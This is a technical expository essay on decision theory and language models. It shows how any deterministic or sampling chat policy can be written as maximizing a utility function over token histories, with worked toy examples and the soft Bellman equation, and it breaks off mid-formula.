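# Representing Any Language Model Policy as Utility Maximization over Token Histories

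## What are a next-token policy, a token history and a utility function?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, given everything written so far, and a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude holds a conversation by repeating that step. A utility function assigns a number to each thing somebody might choose, with higher numbers for what they prefer. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of consistent choice, and economists and philosophers describe a consistent chooser as someone who maximizes such a function. AI researchers have borrowed this description and ask whether chat models have coherent preferences too.

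Whether the claim "this model maximizes a utility function" tells us anything about the model depends on what the function can take as input. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) points out that every rule of behavior, even that of a robot that constantly twitches, maximizes some utility function if the function can depend on the entire history of what the agent saw and did. For a chat model, that history is the whole conversation, so the claim is true of every chat model, including one that writes gibberish. To state a version that could be false, we need to specify what a chat model chooses and what the utility function assigns numbers to.

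### Tokens and policies

Chat models write in tokens, which are sub-word units. A common word is often a single token and a rare one several. The vocabulary, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, runs to somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them. The context is the sequence of tokens so far. For each context the network computes one real number per token, the token's logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

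$$\pi(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Since exponentials are positive, every token gets a probability above zero, even if it would make no sense in that position. Only differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

One token marks the end of a reply. This end-of-sequence token has a probability at each step like any other token, and the reply stops when it comes up. The probability of a whole reply then follows from the chain rule, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of everything before it:

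$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $c$ is the context at the start of the reply and $w_T$ is the end token. If the model is certain to stop sooner or later, the probabilities of all finished replies add up to one. In practice, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes, generation also halts at a maximum length, which keeps the number of possible replies finite, though enormous.

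Aboulalaâ advises against the phrase "predict the next best word" because the network outputs only probabilities, and picking a token from them is a separate step called decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Its output is deterministic, given a rule for ties, but the whole reply may not be the most probable one. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4, and the reply can continue in two equally likely ways after X but in only one way after Y. Greedy decoding picks X and produces a reply with probability 0.3, although the reply beginning with Y has probability 0.4.

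Softmax sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax adjusts how random the draw is. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to one. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, their ratio is four to one. At $T = 2$ the ratio falls to its square root, two to one, and the probabilities become about 0.67 and 0.33. At $T = 0.5$ the ratio rises to its square, sixteen to one, and the probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06. Every token has a nonzero probability at any temperature above zero, but sampling approaches greedy decoding as $T$ shrinks toward zero. As $T$ grows, all tokens become equally likely.

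That residual chance matters in long texts. If implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3 percent at each step, as in Aboulalaâ's example, a 500-token reply is practically certain to contain at least one. Deployed systems therefore usually exclude the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9. All other tokens get a probability of exactly zero.

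A next-token policy is a rule that takes the text so far and gives either the next token or the probability of each possible next token. The policy depends on both the network and the decoding settings. The same trained network has a deterministic policy under greedy decoding, a stochastic one at temperature 1, and another under top-p sampling.

### A conversation as a tree

A chat model produces only part of a conversation. The company or developer running it may begin with standing instructions, called a system prompt, and then the user and the model take turns. *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* (2024) represents the conversation as a game tree, like those game theorists draw for chess. Each node is the sequence of tokens so far, and each branch adds one token. The user picks the branch at some nodes and the model picks it at others, and an end token passes the turn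 to the other side. A token history is the full sequence of tokens in a conversation, whether they came from the system prompt, the user or the model, and it forms a path down this tree. Branches never rejoin because each node contains everything that led to it, so two conversations that begin differently sit at different nodes even if they end in the same sentence.

The model's policy sets the probabilities only at the model's own nodes. Calculating the probability of a complete history also requires a policy for the user. *Playpen* (2025), a study of models learning through dialogue games, states formally that the policies of all the players together induce a distribution over transcripts. A step in the tree can also be a whole reply instead of a token. *ATPO* (2026), which concerns multi-turn medical dialogue, counts the model's whole reply as one large action and each token inside it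 as a small one. "The model's choice" can therefore mean a single token or an entire reply, and anyone making a claim about a model's preferences has to specify which.

A toy model small enough to work out by hand will serve for the arguments that follow. The user opens with one of two prompts. Prompt A is "Tea or coffee?" and prompt B is "Coffee or tea?". After A the model's first token is "tea" with probability 0.8 and "coffee" with probability 0.2. After B it is "tea" with probability 0.3 and "coffee" with probability 0.7. Having written "tea", the model adds "please" with probability 0.6 and otherwise stops. Having written "coffee", it adds "please" with probability 0.9 and otherwise stops. After "please" it always stops, and the conversation is over. The chain rule gives the probability of each reply:

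| Reply | After prompt A | After prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| tea please | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| tea | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| coffee please | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| coffee | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |

Each column sums to one. There are eight complete token histories, four for each prompt. Unlike a real model, the toy model gives all other tokens a probability of exactly zero, as if something like top-p sampling had removed them.

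### Utility, lotteries and the preference domain

In its weakest form, a utility function assigns numbers to options so that a better option always has a higher number. When choices involve no uncertainty, such a function exists for any finite set of options that someone can rank from worst to best, with ties allowed but no cycles. Only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 represent the same ranking as 1, 2 and 300.

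When outcomes are uncertain, the best choice depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order. In decision theory, a lottery is any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it keeps the walker dry but encumbered, which has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home means getting wet (utility 0) or walking dry and unencumbered (utility 10), so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility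 of 4.4, compared with 4 for carrying it, so the walker should leave it at home.

Lotteries can also measure those distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. At some odds, this traveler is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If those odds give a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

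Every utility function has a preference domain, the set of things to which it assigns numbers. In the umbrella example, the domain has three members. For the toy model, the domain could be the eight token histories, the four possible replies regardless of prompt, or just the two drinks. It could also be states of the world, such as whether a cup of tea arrives. Sampling a reply to prompt A is a lottery under any of the first three choices, but the domain determines the prizes. The lottery over replies has four prizes, with the probabilities in the table, and the lottery over drinks has two, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

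### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The umbrella calculation assumed that the walker ranks lotteries by expected utility. In work published in 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started instead from preferences between lotteries and asked which sets of preferences can be described this way. Their answer uses four conditions, called axioms.

The first axiom is completeness, which means that of any two lotteries, the chooser likes one at least as well as the other. How strong this requirement is depends on what a preference is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if preferences are only dispositions to choose, completeness holds automatically, since the chooser must pick something. If they are judgments about what is better, a person may have no view, for example on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty.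 The second axiom is transitivity, which means that someone who likes B at least as well as A, and C at least as well as B, must like C at least as well as A.

Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked worst, middle and best, the chooser finds some gamble between the worst and the best exactly as good as the middle one. Many people balk at this when the worst outcome is death and the best is a gain of ten dollars. Yet the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

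The last axiom, independence, is the one people most famously violate. It requires that if someone likes one lottery at least as well as another, they still do when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. In the early 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais devised a case where this often fails. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same, except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people prefer the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. But within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, so by independence they should not affect the preference. No assignment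 of utilities to these amounts of money yields both preferences.

The theorem concerns a person's preferences between all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. These preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. The theorem describes the person's preferences and does not imply that the person computes expected utilities. Philosophers dispute whether being describable as an expected-utility maximizer amounts to being one.

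Whoever applies the theorem must choose the set of outcomes. The axioms constrain how preferences over those outcomes relate to one another, but they don't determine which outcomes to include. In the toy model, the theorem can be applied to preferences over the eight histories, the four replies or the two drinks.

### A money pump

The usual defense of transitivity, one of the axioms, is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of an academic who has a contract offer for a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. She prefers an assistant professorship at 6,000 because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at 5,500 to the assistant professorship because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. Her preferences therefore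 form a cycle. The dean offers her the assistant professorship in exchange for her current contract and 20 dollars, then the associate professorship for another 20, then the full professorship for 20 more. If she accepts each trade, she ends up with her original contract and 60 dollars less, and the dean can repeat the process.

This argument works only if she treats each offer as though it were the last. If she knew all three offers in advance, she could foresee the result and stop after the first trade, with a contract she prefers to her original one. Gustafsson gives other sequences of offers that exploit even a trader with foresight, but they need their own assumptions about how she expects to choose later. A money pump is therefore an argument for an axiom rather than a proof of it. It also relies on the judgment that the full professorship she holds at the end is the same outcome as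 the one she held at the beginning, less 60 dollars.

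## How can any deterministic chat model be written as a utility maximizer?

Under greedy decoding, a chat model always writes the same next token after a given text. Let $h$ be the text so far and $g(h)$ that next token. To write the model as a utility maximizer, we need a utility function on complete token histories that makes $g(h)$ the best choice every time it is the model's turn. For any $g$, sensible or not, we can build this function from the policy by giving high utility to histories in which every token the model wrote matches $g$.

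The most obvious version of the recipe fails for a system that controls when its own replies end. We can see this in the toy model, which under greedy decoding answers "Tea or coffee?" with "tea please" and "Coffee or tea?" with "coffee please". A utility function has to rate even replies the model would never write, so we need to say how the model would continue them. Suppose "tea", "coffee", "please" and the end token are all available at every step. After "tea" or "coffee", the model writes "please", and after "please" it writes the end token.

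### One point per matching token

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* assigns a utility of 1 to taking action $a$ after history $h$ if the policy would take that action there, and 0 otherwise. A chat model therefore earns one point for each token that matches $g$. Shah adds up the points over time and concludes that the actual policy scores higher than any other, because only it earns a point at every step.

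That conclusion holds if all conversations contain the same number of model tokens. If the number is always 100, the policy earns 100 points, and any other behavior loses a point for each mismatched token. But a chat model ends its own reply by writing the end token, and a longer reply can earn more points.

In the toy model, the greedy reply to prompt A is "tea", "please" and the end token, which scores 3 points. Suppose the model instead writes a second "tea" where the end token should be. That token earns nothing, but the model's own policy would then write "please" and the end token, which earn one point each, so the reply "tea please tea please" scores 4. Each further "tea please" adds one point, so $n$ repetitions score $n + 2$. With room for 1,001 tokens, the highest-scoring reply repeats "tea please" 500 times and scores 502. The greedy model stops after the first "tea please", so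 it does not maximize the utility function meant to describe it.

The same thing can happen to any model with an end token. Let $L(h)$ be the number of tokens the model would still write in its reply after $h$, counting the end token. If it carries on as usual, it earns $L(h)$ points. If it writes some other token $a$ once and then goes back to its policy, it earns nothing for $a$ and $L(ha)$ points after that. The deviation pays whenever

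$$L(ha) > L(h).$$

When the model is about to stop, $L(h)$ is 1, so an extra word raises utility if the model would follow it with at least one more word before stopping. Deviating earlier in a reply can also raise utility. For example, if the model would answer a question with a bare "Yes" but would follow "Well" with three paragraphs, it gets higher utility by opening with "Well".

A commenter on Shah's post points out a related problem, that the agent might depart from the policy to avoid reaching an end state. The commenter co-wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which Shah credits with an earlier version of the construction, and was probably David Krueger, who appeals to the same caveat in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019). The proposed repair is to give no points for any token after the first mismatch. A model that first departs from the policy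 at its tenth token then finishes with 9 points however long it continues, while a model that follows the policy gets at least 10.

Shah replied that he had been assuming a process that never ends, in which case either version works. A chat model can be made to fit that assumption by padding every finished conversation with blank tokens to a fixed length and giving a point for each blank. Writing "tea please" twice then gains nothing, because the extra tokens replace blanks that would have earned points anyway, and the mismatch still loses a point.

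### All or nothing

Another way to remove the reward for length is to judge the conversation as a whole. The utility of a history is then 1 if every token the model wrote in it matches $g$, and 0 otherwise.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses nearly the same construction for a different purpose, to show that a suitable reward function exists in principle. If $H$ is the set of histories in which an agent behaves as its user intends, and $H$ isn't empty, the function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$. To get the all-or-nothing utility function, we replace $H$ with the set of histories that a particular policy could produce, and we give the reward only once, at the end.

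The greedy model maximizes this function because it outputs $g(h)$ at each of its turns, whatever the user writes. Every model token therefore matches, so the utility is 1, the highest any history can have. This holds for any user, including one who types at random or tries to trip the model up, because the utility depends only on whether the model's own tokens match $g$.

In the toy model, only the histories "tea please" after prompt A and "coffee please" after prompt B have utility 1. Repeating "tea please" now gives 0 because the second "tea" appears where the end token should be. A real chat model has a vast number of histories with utility 1, at least one for every way a user might behave.

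This version does not determine the model's next token after a mismatch. Suppose the user has sent prompt A and the reply begins with "coffee". The finished history will have utility 0 whether the model adds "please", stops at once or repeats "coffee" until it reaches the length limit. The greedy model would write "please", but the utility function does not rank that above any other continuation.

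This can happen in practice. Some interfaces let a developer write the opening words of a reply (prefilling), and the model continues from there. Developers also paste in earlier turns that a different model wrote, or edit replies before resuming a conversation. In each case, the context can contain "model" tokens that the model would not have chosen. If those tokens count as mismatches, the all-or-nothing function assigns the same utility to everything the model could write from then on.

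The same function can therefore fit two different models. For example, a second toy model could give the same answers to both prompts but stop right after "coffee" when a user prefills that word in reply to prompt A. Both models get a utility of 1 against every user who doesn't prefill anything, and both are among the tied options against a user who does. The function rationalizes both models, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The repaired version of the point system, which gives no points after the first mismatch, doesn't distinguish between them either.

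### Counting deviations

To cover those cases we need a utility function that keeps track of further mismatches after the first. Let the model's tokens in a history be $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and let $h_i$ be the text before $a_i$. The utility of the history is minus the number of tokens that differ from what the policy would have written:

$$U = -\,\#\{\, i : a_i \neq g(h_i) \,\}$$

The function's maximum value is 0. Minus the number of mismatches equals the number of matches minus the total number of model tokens, so the function awards one point per match, as the point system does, but also subtracts one point for every token the model writes. The subtraction cancels any points a longer reply could gain from extra matches.

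Here are the three utility functions for some replies to prompt A in the toy model:

| Reply to prompt A | Points per match | All or nothing | Minus deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea please | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| tea | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| coffee please | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| coffee | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| tea please tea please | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| tea please tea please tea please | 5 | 0 | −2 |

The greedy reply ranks first in the last two columns but not in the column of points. If someone prefills "coffee", then "coffee please" and "coffee" are tied in the all-or-nothing column, but the deviation count ranks "coffee please" higher, and that is what the greedy model writes. Prompt B works the same way with the drinks swapped, so "coffee please" has no deviations, "coffee" and "tea please" have one each, and "tea" has two.

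To prove this in general, suppose the text so far contains $d$ deviations, whether from the model or someone else. If the model follows its policy from here on, it adds none, and the final utility is $-d$. If it writes any token other than $g(h)$ next, the final utility is at most $-d - 1$, because later tokens can't remove a deviation. So $g(h)$ is strictly better than every alternative, at every context and for every user. Counting prefilled tokens as deviations doesn't change this, because they are part of every available continuation and shift all the utilities equally.

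The argument also covers models with some randomness. A model that departs from $g$ with probability $q$ at some point in a given conversation loses at least $q$ in expected utility. The argument still holds when a reply reaches the maximum length, because the system's cutoff does not add a wrong token.

Any deterministic policy, however erratic, can be written as a utility maximizer because conversation histories form a tree. To contradict a ranking of histories, a model would have to pick one history over another at one point and reverse that choice when the same two were available again. A greedy model can't do that within the tree. As long as it follows its own choices, the reply it is heading for stays the same from one token to the next. If someone else's tokens take it down a different branch, the histories it was heading for are no longer available, so its new choice can't conflict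 with the old one.

The penalty for a deviation can be any positive number, not just one unit. We could set it to 1,000 for writing the wrong drink and 0.001 for leaving out "please", or pick a different positive penalty for every wrong token at every context. The proof still holds, because following the policy incurs no penalty and departing from it always does. So infinitely many utility functions fit the same greedy model, and they differ in how bad they make each mistake. The greedy model's choices determine only which token is best at each context, whereas in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a person's choices between lotteries determine their utility function up to a zero point and a unit.

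### No beliefs about the user are needed

An expected-utility maximizer normally needs beliefs. The walker with the umbrella has to know the chance of rain, and a chat model that maximized some ordinary goal would need to estimate how the user will respond. With the all-or-nothing function or the deviation count, the model needs no such estimate. The greedy policy gets the highest possible utility against each user, so it also gets the highest average utility, whatever probabilities we assign to the users.

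Unlike the deviation count, the point system can make the best reply depend on how the user responds, as a variation on the toy model shows. Suppose the model must now stop after "please", so that it can't pad its reply, but the user can answer back. After "tea please" the user leaves. After "coffee please" the user repeats "Tea or coffee?" with probability $p$, gets the greedy answer, and leaves. The greedy reply earns 3 points. The reply "coffee please" earns 2 points at first and another 3 if the user asks again, for an expected total of $2 + 3p$. If $p$ is above one third, "coffee please" is the better choice, so a maximizer of points would have to predict how likely its users are to ask again. Under the deviation count, "coffee please" loses one unit whatever the value of $p$.

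So the word "expected" is unnecessary in the versions that succeed. They don't use continuity and independence, the two axioms about gambles, because the model never has to weigh a chance of something good against a chance of something bad. Shah similarly notes that the axioms require only transitive preferences in his own version, which assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action will lead to. The deviation count doesn't need the gamble axioms either, and it doesn't assume that anybody can predict the user. This argument doesn't cover random sampling of the model's own tokens, since a model that sometimes writes "tea" and sometimes "coffee" after the same text has no single token $g(h)$ to match.

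### Computing the utility takes the model itself

To find a transcript's deviation count, we compare each token in the model's turns with the model's top choice at that position. The utility function therefore consists of the model plus a counter for the mismatches. For a 500-token reply, it has to get the model's top choice at 500 positions.

Storing the answers in a table instead would work in principle but not in practice, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ different texts of twenty tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The only practical way to store $g$ is as a program that computes it, and for a chat model the program we have is the trained network. A simpler policy has a simpler utility function. For a program that always writes "tea" until it runs out of room, the utility is minus the number of tokens that aren't "tea".

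We can also recover the policy from the deviation count, because at any context $h$, $g(h)$ is the only token that doesn't lower the best utility still attainable. The function and the policy therefore contain the same information. Someone who wants to use the function to predict the reply to a new prompt must first run the model on that prompt or compute its output some other way.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* raises a practical version of this issue for its own reward function. A function that rewards membership in $H$ may exist, but a trained reward model might lack the capacity to represent it or be unable to learn it from a reasonable amount of data. Representing the deviation count exactly takes as much capacity as representing the policy.

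### Where the construction came from

The central idea predates chat models. In 1996 the philosopher James Dreier argued in "Rational Preference" that behavior alone can't reveal intransitive preferences if we distinguish a person's options finely enough. Shah found the article after publishing his post and said it had basically all of the post's technical content.

By then, AI theorists were familiar with utility over histories. In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards that usually depend on the current situation and the action taken in it. Some theorists study agents whose rewards can depend on their whole history. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, catalog the ways learning agents can become misaligned, and Everitt also co-authored the reward-modeling paper. When rewards can depend on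 the whole history, a theorist can define a reward for matching a fixed policy.

Shah mentioned in his post that he thought he had seen the construction somewhere else but couldn't remember where. A commenter suggested the forum LessWrong, where the commenter had called it the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function" a couple of times to imply that it was useless. The name refers to a man who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. People who disagree with Shah about what follows from the construction have generally accepted the construction itself. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, for instance, calls his argument "technically sound" but disputes its importance.

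AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* later gives a weaker version of this result, that any observed history of behavior is consistent with coherence because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. This is enough to account for a single transcript. If the toy model's user opened with prompt A and got "tea please", we can rank that history first. But the function must also rank the replies to prompt B, where that history can't occur, and the observed transcript doesn't determine their ranking. The deviation count ranks them all, but it needs the whole policy as input, including what the model would write after texts that nobody has ever sent it.

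## Does the construction still work when the model samples its tokens?

Most chat models sample their tokens, so the same text can lead to different continuations. Such a model doesn't maximize the utility function that subtracts one for each deviation. After prompt A, the toy model writes "tea please", which has no deviations, with probability 0.48. It writes "tea" or "coffee please", which have one deviation each, with a combined probability of 0.50, and "coffee", which has two, with probability 0.02. Its expected utility is therefore −0.54, while greedy decoding of the same network gets 0. To represent the sampling model as a maximizer, we need a utility function that makes the sampling itself optimal. Under plain expected utility, such functions exist but contain almost no information about the model.

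### Randomizing is optimal only between ties

Let $U(y)$ be the utility of reply $y$ to a given prompt, and let $M$ be the highest utility of any reply. A policy that produces each reply with probability $p(y)$ has expected utility

$$\sum_y p(y)\,U(y) \le M.$$

The two sides are equal only if every reply with positive probability has utility $M$. If one had less, the policy could do better by shifting that reply's probability to a best reply. The same reasoning applies to single tokens, so a policy that randomizes between next tokens is optimal only if all the tokens it might write lead to the same expected utility.

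*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) treats decoding as the choice of a probability distribution over next tokens and derives a condition that leads to the same result. When the objective is only the expected score, all tokens with positive probability must have the same score.

Softmax sampling gives every token a positive probability, so for sampling to maximize utility in a single-turn exchange, every possible reply to a prompt must have the same utility, including gibberish. In the toy model, "coffee" has the same utility as "tea please", although the model writes "coffee" 2 percent of the time and "tea please" 48 percent. This utility can differ from prompt to prompt, since the model doesn't choose its prompts.

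If the sampling policy has to be optimal against every user, the utility can depend only on the opening prompt, even in longer conversations. Against particular users, the utility could also depend on what the user does later, as long as each of the model's tokens led to the same expected utility. Consider two histories with the same opening prompt. If they first differ at one of the model's tokens, some user's fixed way of responding is compatible with both. Against that user, the sampling model has some chance of producing either history, so the two must have equal utility. If they first differ at a user's token, we can compare each with a third history that has the same prompt but differs from both at the model's first token. Both have the same utility as the third, so they have the same utility as each other.

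Under the independence axiom, the model can't prefer the 80/20 lottery over drinks to both tea for certain and coffee for certain. If tea is at least as good as coffee, replacing some of the coffee in a lottery with tea can't make the lottery worse, so tea for certain is at least as good as any mixture of the two.

So the statement "this model maximizes expected utility" is still true of a sampling model, because a constant utility function makes it true. The same constant function also fits the toy model with its probabilities reversed, and a model that picks every token uniformly at random. We therefore can't recover anything about the model's policy from a constant, whereas we could recover the whole greedy policy from the deviation count. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), which studies how to infer an agent's rewards from its behavior,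 mentions constant rewards as a "pathological case" for this reason.

### What truncation changes

Top-k and top-p sampling give some tokens a probability of exactly zero, which allows a utility function with slightly more structure. The utility can be defined as minus the number of the model's tokens that the truncation rule would have excluded. A model sampled this way never writes such a token, so it always gets the maximum utility of 0, whatever the user does.

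Suppose the toy model uses top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.75. After prompt A, "tea" alone has probability 0.8, so the rule excludes "coffee". After "tea", reaching the threshold takes both "please" (0.6) and the end token (0.4). The model therefore answers "tea please" 60 percent of the time and "tea" 40 percent. Both replies have utility 0, while "coffee please" has utility −1. The utility function identifies which tokens the model might write, but it would fit equally well if the model gave these two replies 1 and 99 percent of the time. With top-k sampling at $k = 1$, only the most probable token remains, and the function becomes the deviation count for greedy decoding.

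### Adding a bonus for randomness

To keep the probabilities, we can change what the model maximizes. The entropy of a distribution measures how spread out it is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$$

It is 0 when one reply is certain and $\ln N$ when $N$ replies are equally likely. An entropy-regularized objective is expected utility plus a bonus proportional to entropy. Let $\pi(y)$ be the model's actual probability of reply $y$ to the prompt, and set the utility of the reply to $\ln \pi(y)$. With a bonus of exactly $H(p)$, a policy $p$ scores

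$$\sum_y p(y)\ln \pi(y) + H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $p$ from $\pi$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is positive unless the two are identical, when it is zero. The model itself is therefore the unique optimum, with a score of 0. Here are three policies for answering prompt A, scored with the toy model's log-probabilities:

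| Policy | Expected utility | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toy model, sampling | −1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Always "tea please" | −0.73 | 0 | −0.73 |
| All four replies equally likely | −1.88 | 1.39 | −0.49 |

Always giving the most probable reply has the highest expected utility of the three, but its bonus is zero. At the optimum, $U(y) - \ln p(y)$ is the same for every reply, so a rare reply's larger bonus offsets its lower utility. As a reply's probability approaches zero, its bonus per unit of probability grows without limit, so the optimum never excludes a reply. For truncated sampling, *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) keeps the same entropy term and restricts the choice to the tokens that remain after truncation.

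A model that maximizes this objective is no longer an expected-utility maximizer in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because it ranks the toy model's lottery over replies above each individual reply, which violates the independence axiom. The unit of utility is also no longer arbitrary. Doubling every utility without changing the bonus makes the optimal probabilities proportional to the squares of the old ones, as sampling at temperature 0.5 would. Cao and colleagues point out that a larger weight on the bonus makes the probabilities more even, and that a weight approaching zero brings back an ordinary maximizer.

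The recovered utilities also depend on the form of the bonus. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a large family of other bonus terms would work in place of entropy, each with its own recovered reward. For example, if we replace entropy with a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities, the utility that makes the toy model optimal is the probability itself, not its logarithm. With logarithms, the gap between "coffee please" and "coffee" is 2.20, and the gap between "tea please" and "coffee please" is 0.98. With the squared penalty, these gaps are 0.16 and 0.30. Which difference looks more important therefore depends on the bonus we choose, even though both utilities fit the model's behavior perfectly.

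### From utilities of replies to probabilities of tokens

The log-probability utility is defined on whole replies, but a chat model picks one token at a time. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact translation between the two. Suppose that writing token $y$ after text $s$ earns a reward $r(s,y)$, and that the utility of a reply is the sum of its tokens' rewards. Any utility over replies can be written this way, by assigning the whole utility to the end token and zero to the others.

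The translation works backward from the ends of replies. It computes a score $q(s,y)$ for each token and a value $V(s)$ for each text:

$$q(s,\text{end}) = r(s,\text{end})$$

$$q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V(sy) \quad \text{for any other token } y$$

$$V(s) = \ln \sum_y e^{q(s,y)}$$

Here $sy$ is the text $s$ with $y$ added. The value $V(s)$ is the highest total of expected reward and entropy that any policy can get from $s$ onward. The score of a token is its immediate reward plus the value of the resulting text. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the soft Bellman equation, "soft" because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. Applying softmax to the scores gives the optimal next-token policy.

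For the toy model after prompt A, we put all the reward on the end token. The four replies then have utilities ln 0.48, ln 0.32, ln 0.18 and ln 0.02, and the calculation runs from the longest texts back to the start:

| Reply so far | Scores $q$ | Value $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| tea please | end: ln 0.48 | ln 0.48 |
| coffee please | end: ln 0.18 | ln 0.18 |
| tea | please: ln 0.48; end: ln 0.32 | ln 0.80 |
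| coffee | please: ln 0.18; end: ln 0.02 | ln 0.20 |
| (nothing yet) | tea: ln 0.80; coffee: ln 0.20 | ln 1 = 0 |

The first token's scores are ln 0.8 for "tea" and ln 0.2 for "coffee", so the softmax returns the original model's probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2. After "tea", the probability of "please" is 0.48/0.80 = 0.6, which also matches the original model.

To go the other way, we start from the model's logits, treat them as the scores $q$, and subtract:

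$$r(s,y) = q(s,y) - V(sy), \qquad r(s,\text{end}) = q(s,\text{end})$$

This works for every model. The probability of each token is $e^{q(s,y) - V(s)}$, so the log-probability of a reply is the sum of its scores minus the sum of the values at each position. Subtracting the next position's value from each score gives a reward. This leaves only the value at the prompt, which is the same for all replies to that prompt, so the probability of a reply is proportional to $e^R$, where $R$ is the sum of its rewards. Blondel and colleagues call this correspondence between scores and rewards a bijection, meaning that each set of scores corresponds to exactly one set of rewards and vice versa.

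Computing the rewards for a reply from an existing model requires only the logits at each position, so the work grows in proportion to the reply's length. Going the other way, from an arbitrary reward to its optimal policy, requires summing over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. A network trained toward a given reward therefore only approximates the optimal policy. Blondel and colleagues prove that if the network's logits are off by at most $\varepsilon$ and replies have at most $T$ tokens, the KL divergence between its distribution over replies and the optimal one is at most $2T\varepsilon$. This error doesn't arise here because we start with the model and derive the reward from it.

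The log-probability utility also works for conversations with several turns. The utility of a history is the sum of the log-probabilities of the model's own tokens, and the bonus is the entropy of its choice at each of those tokens. A policy's total score is minus the sum of its expected KL divergences from the model's own probabilities, taken over the model's choices. The user's probabilities cancel from each divergence and affect only how often each context comes up. Following the model's own probabilities is therefore best whatever the user does, so the model needs no beliefs about the user, as with the deviation count.

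### Why different token rewards give the same policy

In the table, all the reward was on the end token. If we instead use the log-probabilities of the toy model's tokens as its logits, every value $V$ is zero, and the inverse formula gives different rewards. The rewards for the reply "tea please" are now ln 0.8 for "tea", ln 0.6 for "please" and ln 1 = 0 for the end token, which still add up to ln 0.48.

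In general, we can attach any number $\Phi(s)$ to each text $s$, with zero for finished replies, and replace the reward $r(s,y)$ with

$$r(s,y) + \Phi(sy) - \Phi(s).$$

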